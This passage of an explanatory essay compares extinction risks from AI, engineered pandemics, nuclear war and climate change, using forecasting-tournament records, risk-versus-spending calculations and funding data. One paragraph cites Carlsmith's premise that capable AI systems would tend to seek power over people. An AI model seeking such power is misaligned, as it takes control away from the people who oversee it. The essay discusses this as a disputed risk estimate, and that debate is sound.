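| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. The same improvement in language models contributed to all four results, so they are not independent. Treating them as a single surprise gives odds of about 2.5 to 1 in favour of the specialists' view of AI progress, which is good evidence that they understood it better. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns gives about 65 to 1, but that figure would be valid only if the results were independent.

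Later surveys also suggest that experts underestimate what AI can do. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, found that experts and superforecasters both thought AI would need until about 2030 to acquire certain dangerous abilities. AI gained some of them within months, according to the study. In 2026 the institute said that recent test results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating AI progress.

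Climate specialists made the opposite mistake, expecting technology in their own field to advance faster than it did. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The specialists also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about twice the superforecasters' forecast and 60 times the true amount. If specialists in general expect their own subject to advance quickly, this would explain the forecasts of both the climate and AI specialists, and the AI specialists would have been partly lucky that AI did advance quickly. Across all 38 settled questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

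### Why the record says little about extinction

Someone who correctly predicts how fast AI improves can still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone. After the tournament, the organisers asked the superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the AI specialists' 3%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what would happen after such systems arrived, which test scores have not settled.

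The participants who were most and least worried about AI also agreed on most of the tournament's shorter-range questions. Where their forecasts for 2030 match, the outcome can't show which group is right about 2100.

Humanity's survival to 2100 would be little evidence of whose estimate was better, because both groups thought survival very likely. Specialists who gave extinction a 3% chance gave survival 97%, while superforecasters who gave extinction 0.38% gave survival 99.62%. If humanity survives, an observer who began by trusting both equally should put the chance that the superforecasters had the better estimate at 50.7%.

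Scores can also be misleading for rare disasters, because a forecaster who always says they won't happen will have an excellent record until one does. The proliferation experts in Tetlock and colleagues' study scored better than the non-experts on nuclear war because they gave it a lower chance and it didn't happen. If there had been a nuclear war between 1997 and 2007, they would have scored worse.

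The superforecasters have a good record on elections and wars, but that is weak support for their low estimate of extinction risk from AI. The specialists' high estimate likewise gets weak support from their better forecasts of AI test scores. One of the next useful comparisons comes in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would have agreed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the specialists gave 9%.

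Experts and general forecasters agree when they have good evidence. Astral Codex Ten observes that the two groups gave similar estimates for global warming and natural epidemics, where they could rely on past data. In the biological survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that top general forecasters gave much the same answers as the experts. When Parry and colleagues told participants how beginners had performed in the laboratory trial and what everyone else had forecast, the participants' estimates of biological risk moved closer together.

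### If every field exaggerates

Bias among specialists would change the ranking only if some fields exaggerated more than others. The table shows the specialists' estimates of extinction risk, first uncorrected and then corrected in different ways.

| Hazard | Specialists' estimate | Every estimate divided by 5 | Only AI divided by 8 | Superforecasters' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.6% | 0.38% | 0.38% |
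| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.2% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.11% | 0.55% | 0.074% |

If every field exaggerated fivefold, each risk would be a fifth of its estimated size, but the ranking would stay the same. If only AI specialists exaggerated, and did so eightfold, AI would fall from first place to last. A critic who reaches the second result by believing superforecasters about AI and specialists about every other risk would need a good reason to treat the fields so differently.

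Specialist bias can't explain why AI ranks first as a cause of extinction, because superforecasters with no professional interest in AI also put it first. Replacing the specialists' figures with the superforecasters' changes AI's estimated risk from 5.5 to 5.1 times that of nuclear war, and from 3 to 38 times that of engineered pathogens. Ord wasn't an AI specialist either, although he belonged to a research community that worried about AI.

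The argument that specialists overrate the hazard they study is stronger for catastrophes that most people would survive. Specialists thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to kill a tenth of humanity, while superforecasters thought the opposite. The ranking here depends on which group one believes, because the gap between their estimates is nearly three times as large for AI as for nuclear war.

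The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Exaggerating the Risks*, a series on his blog Reflective Altruism, that published arguments do not support effective altruists' high estimates of the risks from climate change, AI and engineered pathogens. For example, he criticizes a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that divides the danger from AI into a chain of premises and gives each a probability. Thorstad thinks Carlsmith offers too little argument for the premise that capable systems would tend to seek power over people. If the estimates for several hazards are weakly supported, readers have reason to be wary of other estimates from the same community that nobody has yet examined as closely.

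Thorstad criticizes a group of people who estimate all the hazards, rather than separate professions that each promote their own. The tournament gives this some support, because participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war, as one would expect if some people are more pessimistic than others. But if pessimism raises every estimate by the same factor, the ranking stays the same. Thorstad's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt the size of these risks than to rank AI lower.

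A critic could still argue that specialists exaggerate more in some fields than in others because there is less evidence to check their claims against. Someone who claims that nuclear war is certain within ten years has to explain 81 years without one, but there is no comparable record for testing a claim about superintelligent AI. This is a reasonable argument for correcting AI estimates more than nuclear ones, though on Ord's figures AI would rank below nuclear war only if its risk were exaggerated over a hundred times as much. The same argument applies to engineered pandemics, where the gap between specialists and superforecasters is wider than for AI.

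## Size of a risk versus the value of further work on it

Correcting specialists' estimates for bias would change the apparent size of each risk, but a donor deciding where to give or a graduate deciding what to work on needs to know more than size. Heart disease kills far more people than house fires, yet a town with good hospitals and no smoke alarms may save more lives by spending its next $10,000 on alarms. Likewise, the next dollar may do more good against a smaller catastrophic risk than against the largest one.

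### The value of the next dollar

The marginal value of work on a problem is the good that the next dollar or worker does. It is the product of three things:

- size, meaning the good that solving the whole problem would do;
- solvability, meaning the share of the problem that disappears when total effort grows by 1%;
- neglectedness, meaning the percentage that one more dollar adds to total effort.

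A dollar adds a larger percentage to a small budget than to a large one, so the value of the next dollar is proportional to:

size × solvability ÷ money already spent

Suppose a hazard has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the world has spent $1 billion on reducing that risk, and spending 1% more would remove 0.05% of it. An extra $10 million would then lower the risk by 0.005 percentage points. If the world had spent only $100 million, the same reduction would cost $1 million.

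When solvability stays constant, every doubling of total spending reduces the risk by the same amount. Going from $1 million to $2 million helps as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion, at a thousandth of the cost. Progress grows with the logarithm of spending, so the benefit of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. Constant solvability is plausible when researchers make the easiest discoveries first. It poorly describes projects such as developing a vaccine, where the first half of the money provides no protection unless the project is finished.

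### Staff and grants for AI and pandemics

Ord's figures make AI three times as large a risk as engineered pandemics. If the two problems are equally solvable, an additional worker does as much good in one field as in the other when AI has three times as many workers. Around 2020, about 18% of the most committed members of the effective altruism movement worked on AI alignment and about 4% on biosecurity, a ratio of 4.5. An additional worker would therefore have done 1.5 times as much good on pandemics. A biosecurity worker used this calculation to argue that more people should enter biosecurity, and acknowledged having a personal interest in the conclusion.

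Those shares are old. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field's growth, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, but there is no matching count for people working on the worst pandemics. Grants can also be compared, though those figures are several years old too. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) added up what Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had given by December 2021.

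| Measure of effort | AI | Biosecurity | Ratio | Where the next unit does more good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of committed effective altruists, about 2020 | 18% | 4% | 4.5 | Pandemics, by 1.5 times |
| Open Philanthropy grants to December 2021 | $196 million | $99 million | 2 | AI, by 1.5 times |

With the same formula and risk estimates, counting people gives the opposite answer to counting money. Cremer and Kemp also point out that some of the AI grants were unrelated to existential risk, and leaving those out would strengthen the case for AI. Neither row includes governments, which matter much more for pandemics than for AI safety.

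### What the world spends on each hazard

Climate change receives by far the most money. Investment in clean energy exceeds $2 trillion a year, although much of it comes from companies and households that expect to make or save money. Charities and individuals gave between $9 billion and $16 billion to cut emissions in 2023, according to the ClimateWorks Foundation. Little of this funds research on extreme warming, which Kemp says is neglected.

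Governments spend billions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war and the spread of nuclear weapons. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) gives $2 billion as the 2021 nonproliferation budget of the American agency that maintains the country's warheads. Private money is much scarcer. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, then the largest private funder of nuclear policy work, announced that it would leave the field after a last round of grants. Its departure reduced private funding from roughly $50 million a year to roughly $30 million. The foundation left because an outside review found that it was not on course to meet its goal of persuading governments to give up the materials used in bombs, not because of AI.

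The World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that countries needed about $31 billion a year to prepare properly for pandemics and were at least $10 billion short, which implies that about $20 billion was available or expected. The money covers laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers, mostly with natural outbreaks in mind. The United States has since made deep cuts. In August 2025 its health department ended 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines, the kind that companies produced fastest against Covid-19. The government also closed USAID, the aid agency that had helped poorer countries detect outbreaks.

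Funding for AI safety started very small but is growing quickly. Charitable spending on it was probably a little over $100 million in 2024. By then the British government had put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, promised $25 billion for health research and for protecting society from AI's dangers, without saying how it would divide the money. If a tenth of it went to AI safety over ten years, spending would rise by $250 million a year. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, some of which may also go to AI safety. None of these figures includes what AI companies spend on making their own models safe.

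The table divides Ord's risk estimates by some of this spending. Only the ratios between rows are meaningful, and comparing them assumes that the problems are equally solvable and that a year's budget is a fair guide to total spending.

| Hazard | Money counted | $ billion a year | Ord's risk | Risk divided by money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Charitable spending on safety | 0.1 | 10% | 100 |
| Nuclear war | Charitable spending | 0.03 | 0.1% | 3 |
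| Nuclear war | One American nonproliferation budget | 2 | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| Engineered pandemics | Preparedness of every kind | 20 | 3.3% | 0.17 |
| Climate change | Charitable spending on emissions | 12 | 0.1% | 0.008 |

On these figures, neglectedness strengthens the case for AI. If the two risks were equally solvable, the next dollar would do about 600 times as much good on AI as on pandemics, and differences in solvability are unlikely to close that gap. Denkenberger and colleagues guess that doubling all the work on AI safety would prevent 3% of AI catastrophes. Even if doubling the work on pandemics prevented every catastrophic pandemic, pandemics would be only 33 times as solvable as AI risk.

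An advocate of work on pathogens can reasonably reply that most of the $20 billion would do little against a pathogen designed to end civilisation. If only 1% of it counts, the gap shrinks to a factor of about six. The next dollar would then be better spent on pathogens if doubling that work prevented more than 18% of catastrophic pandemics. This is conceivable, because few countries have paid for stockpiles of masks, a known remedy.

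The comparison with nuclear war depends more on the risk estimates. If we use the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk (0.38% for AI and 0.074% for nuclear war) and count only charitable money, the next dollar does about 1.5 times as much good on AI as on nuclear war. The inputs are far too rough for a difference of that size to matter, so a donor who accepts the superforecasters' estimates could reasonably choose either.

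### Food that grows without sunlight

Work on a hazard can be well funded overall while one of the best ways to reduce it gets almost no money. Governments spend billions on preventing nuclear war, but hardly anyone pays for plans to feed the survivors. Denkenberger and colleagues studied "resilient foods", which people could produce if smoke blocked the sun for years. Examples include mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. They estimated that less than $1 million had gone directly into this work, mostly as volunteers' time.

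They compared it with AI safety because many people who study existential risk consider AI the greatest danger. Their model gave each uncertain quantity a range instead of a single value, drew from those ranges up to 32,000 times, and calculated how much of humanity's long-term future a dollar would save in each case. They ran two versions. One used a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and the other used the judgement of Anders Sandberg, one of the authors. These are the average inputs for a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia:

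| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Loss of humanity's long-term prospects if it happens | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that a food programme would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Cost of the programme | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years for which it would stay useful | 20 | 75 |

The model also covered smaller disasters that suddenly cut world food production by about a tenth. It included a small deduction for the possibility that governments would build more weapons if they knew about a backup food supply.

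For AI, the inputs imply roughly a 5% risk of existential catastrophe over a century. The inputs also include about 500 people working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrive. Adding a researcher costs $6 million over a career and draws others in, so the field eventually gains 2.3 people on average. Denkenberger and colleagues expected AI safety to receive $3 billion anyway, so they compared money for foods with the value of a dollar given to AI safety beyond that amount.

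The table shows how many times as much good a dollar does when spent on foods as when spent on AI safety. The percentages are the shares of simulated cases in which foods did better.

| Dollar spent on foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 times (98%) | 100 times (99%) |
| The average dollar of the programme | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
| The 100-millionth dollar | 6 times (84%) | 4 times (93%) |

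The advantage shrinks down each column because of diminishing returns. By the 100-millionth dollar, the cheap and useful steps, such as making sure governments know these foods exist, are already done.

Both kinds of work also look worthwhile to someone who cares only about people now alive. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that AI safety work saves a life for $16 to $12,000 on average, and that preparing for the smaller food disasters saves one for 20 cents to $400. They compare these figures with $900 to $7,000 for the health charities that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has assessed.

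### How far to trust the comparison

The survey went to 32 people and eight replied, including two of the paper's authors. Four of the eight were affiliated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which ran the survey and promotes these foods. The authors acknowledge that this may have biased the answers in the foods' favour.

Some of the answers are also hard to believe. On average, the respondents thought that a sudden 10% loss of world food production would destroy 13% of humanity's long-term potential, while Sandberg put the figure at 0.03%. In the survey version of the model, such a loss of food production happens about three times a century. The survey question gave as an example the volcanic eruption that ruined the summer of 1816, which does not seem to have done much harm to humanity's long-term prospects.

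In Sandberg's more cautious version, nuclear war is still a far greater threat to the long-term future than in Ord's estimates. A 0.5% chance of war each year and a 7% loss if it happens give an expected loss of about 3.4% over a century, 34 times Ord's figure. The model's risk for AI is about half of Ord's. With Ord's numbers for both risks, the next dollar spent on foods would do about 1.6 times as much good as one spent on AI safety, rather than 100 times as much. The 100-millionth dollar would do about 16 times as much good if spent on AI safety instead. On Ord's figures, the first few million dollars for foods might therefore still be a good investment, but the whole programme would not be better than AI safety.

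The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, asked three people to evaluate *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. One reviewer thought it absurd on its face that about $86 million could prevent some 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war, and noted that the model assumes supply chains survive. The authors agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it.

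The same reviewer objected that the paper had not tested other patterns of returns. If a food is useless until it is fully developed, the first dollar achieves nothing, and the figure of 400 has no meaning. The reply was that early research is cheap and raises the chance that later work succeeds. That reply is reasonable for planning and spreading information, but less so for building a pilot factory.

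A ratio can also look impressive because the alternative is poor. If money for AI safety did almost no good, foods could be 100 times better and still be a bad investment. The reviewer wanted each programme compared with doing nothing. The authors replied that their model does give an absolute value for each dollar, and that they had meant to attract money to foods, not to take it away from AI safety. The model's robustness test varied only the assumptions about food. Three inputs in the survey version, or five in Sandberg's, had to take pessimistic values together before AI safety came out ahead. The test didn't show how the result would change if AI were more dangerous or safety work more effective.

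The paper's broader point does not depend on its exact numbers. In a companion study, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues conclude that AI safety is more important overall and deserves more money in total, but they think some money should go now to preparing for the loss of industry. Both can be true if the smaller problem has received almost no funding.

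### Ranking actions instead of hazards

Seth Baum, co-founder of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, would rather rank actions than hazards. When asked in an online discussion which risks worried him most, he declined to rank them, saying that the risks are connected and that people sometimes have better opportunities to reduce the smaller ones. For example, some astronomers should perhaps work on asteroids even though a large impact is very unlikely.

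In *What Are the Best Ways to Prevent Global Catastrophe?* (2015), Baum adds that the best action depends on each person's skills and opportunities, so there may be no single most important risk for everyone to work on. A virologist might do more good on pandemics and a programmer on AI, even if both accept every figure in Ord's table.

Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, give a formula for comparing actions:

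cost-effectiveness = (chance of catastrophe without the action − chance with it) ÷ cost × severity

If all global catastrophes were equally bad, severity would cancel out of a comparison between two actions. Baum and Barrett admit that the assumption of equal severity is a simplification. The simplification matters a great deal when comparing AI with nuclear war, because an AI catastrophe seems more likely to end in extinction.

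They compare choosing actions on a limited budget to packing a knapsack, where the most valuable item for its size might not leave enough room for the best combination. Suppose a government has $100 million and these options, with invented figures:

| Action | Cost | Reduction in risk | Reduction per $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety tests | $60 million | 0.009 points | 0.0015 points |
| Masks | $50 million | 0.007 points | 0.0014 points |
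| Crisis hotlines | $50 million | 0.007 points | 0.0014 points |

The tests reduce risk most per dollar, but buying them leaves too little money for masks or hotlines. Masks and hotlines together cut the risk by 0.014 points, which is more than the tests do, so the government should fund those two instead. This problem matters less to a donor who can pay for part of a project.

Ranking actions instead of risks avoids the question of whether a pandemic that AI makes possible counts as an AI risk or a disease risk. But it still requires the disputed probabilities, because nobody can calculate how much a safety test reduces the risk from AI without some idea of how large that risk is.

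This approach can still favor work on AI. In its plans for 2019, GCRI called AI its largest focus. It said that advice on AI policy was in great demand, that few people were working on it, and that the institute had a head start. It also said that many of its funders had asked it to concentrate on AI, a reason that has more to do with where money was available than with where it would do the most good.

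### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but for years it also worked a good deal on other problems. In 2025 it decided to focus mainly on AI. According to its *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it did so because artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive within a decade, few people had worked on the dangers, and there was still time to influence the technology before laws and customs became fixed.

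The newest of these arguments is about timing. If people can do useful safety work only before such systems arrive, money that comes afterwards achieves little. Until January 2026 the organisation's page said "AGI by 2030". The organisation now considers 2030 to 2035 more likely than the years before 2030, and gives neither period a probability above 50%. A later date weakens the argument for hurrying but doesn't remove it. Work on nuclear war is arguably urgent too, since a war could happen in any year.

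80,000 Hours expects to do little or no research on careers in other fields, and acknowledges that this will make those fields more neglected. It suggests that someone else could set up a service for people who want to work on biosecurity or nuclear security. Its shift makes the next worker in those fields slightly more valuable, according to the formula for marginal value. It also says that not everyone should work on AI, even though it thinks most of the very best opportunities are there.

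### Whether attention to AI comes at the expense of other hazards

Most critics who call talk of extinction from AI a distraction mean, like Mitchell, that it distracts from the harm AI does now, but some also mean that it distracts from other catastrophic risks. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied to the extinction statement on the day it appeared, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. Covid-19 was still spreading, the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and dangerous warming had probably begun, whereas they thought most signatories believed runaway AI was still some way off. That last part of their argument has weakened as AI systems have improved, but the other hazards are no less urgent.

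According to the article in Noema, treating extinction from AI as a global priority would probably distract people from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Governments can pass only so many laws each year, researchers have limited time, and people tend to copy one another's worries. These limits are also, in its account, why societies spend little on deflecting asteroids, although an asteroid could wipe out humanity.

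The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), asks why people shouldn't care about both the immediate and the long-term risks of AI. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that concern for one rules out concern for the other, but it doesn't address limited budgets, since a dollar spent on one problem can't be spent on another.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether warnings of extinction make people less worried about AI's present harms. The experiments were run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could do. In the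 later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The headlines about extinction raised readers' ratings of AI's ability to cause existential disasters by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, false information or lost jobs. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. One result suggested that the headlines might distract readers from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of the usual standard of significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms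 than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people forget AI's other harms, but it doesn't test whether AI draws concern away from nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the importance of other social issues, but their article reports no results for that question. They also measured opinions after a few headlines, whereas critics worry about the effect of years of news coverage on laws and budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes herself qualified the claim, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

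The history of funding gives only a little evidence that AI has drawn resources away from other risks. The two best-known recent losses, MacArthur's departure from nuclear work and the US cuts to vaccine projects, had causes other than AI. But 80,000 Hours dropped research on other hazards to work on AI, and GCRI's funders asked it for work on AI, although it was set up to study all global catastrophic risks together.

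Moving money to AI could do real damage to a field with a small budget. Private funding for nuclear work is about $30 million a year, so one donor who moved $10 million from nuclear policy to AI would cut it by a third. If all of the roughly $100 million that charities spend on AI safety had come out of pandemic preparedness, the $20 billion for pandemics would have fallen by only half a percent.
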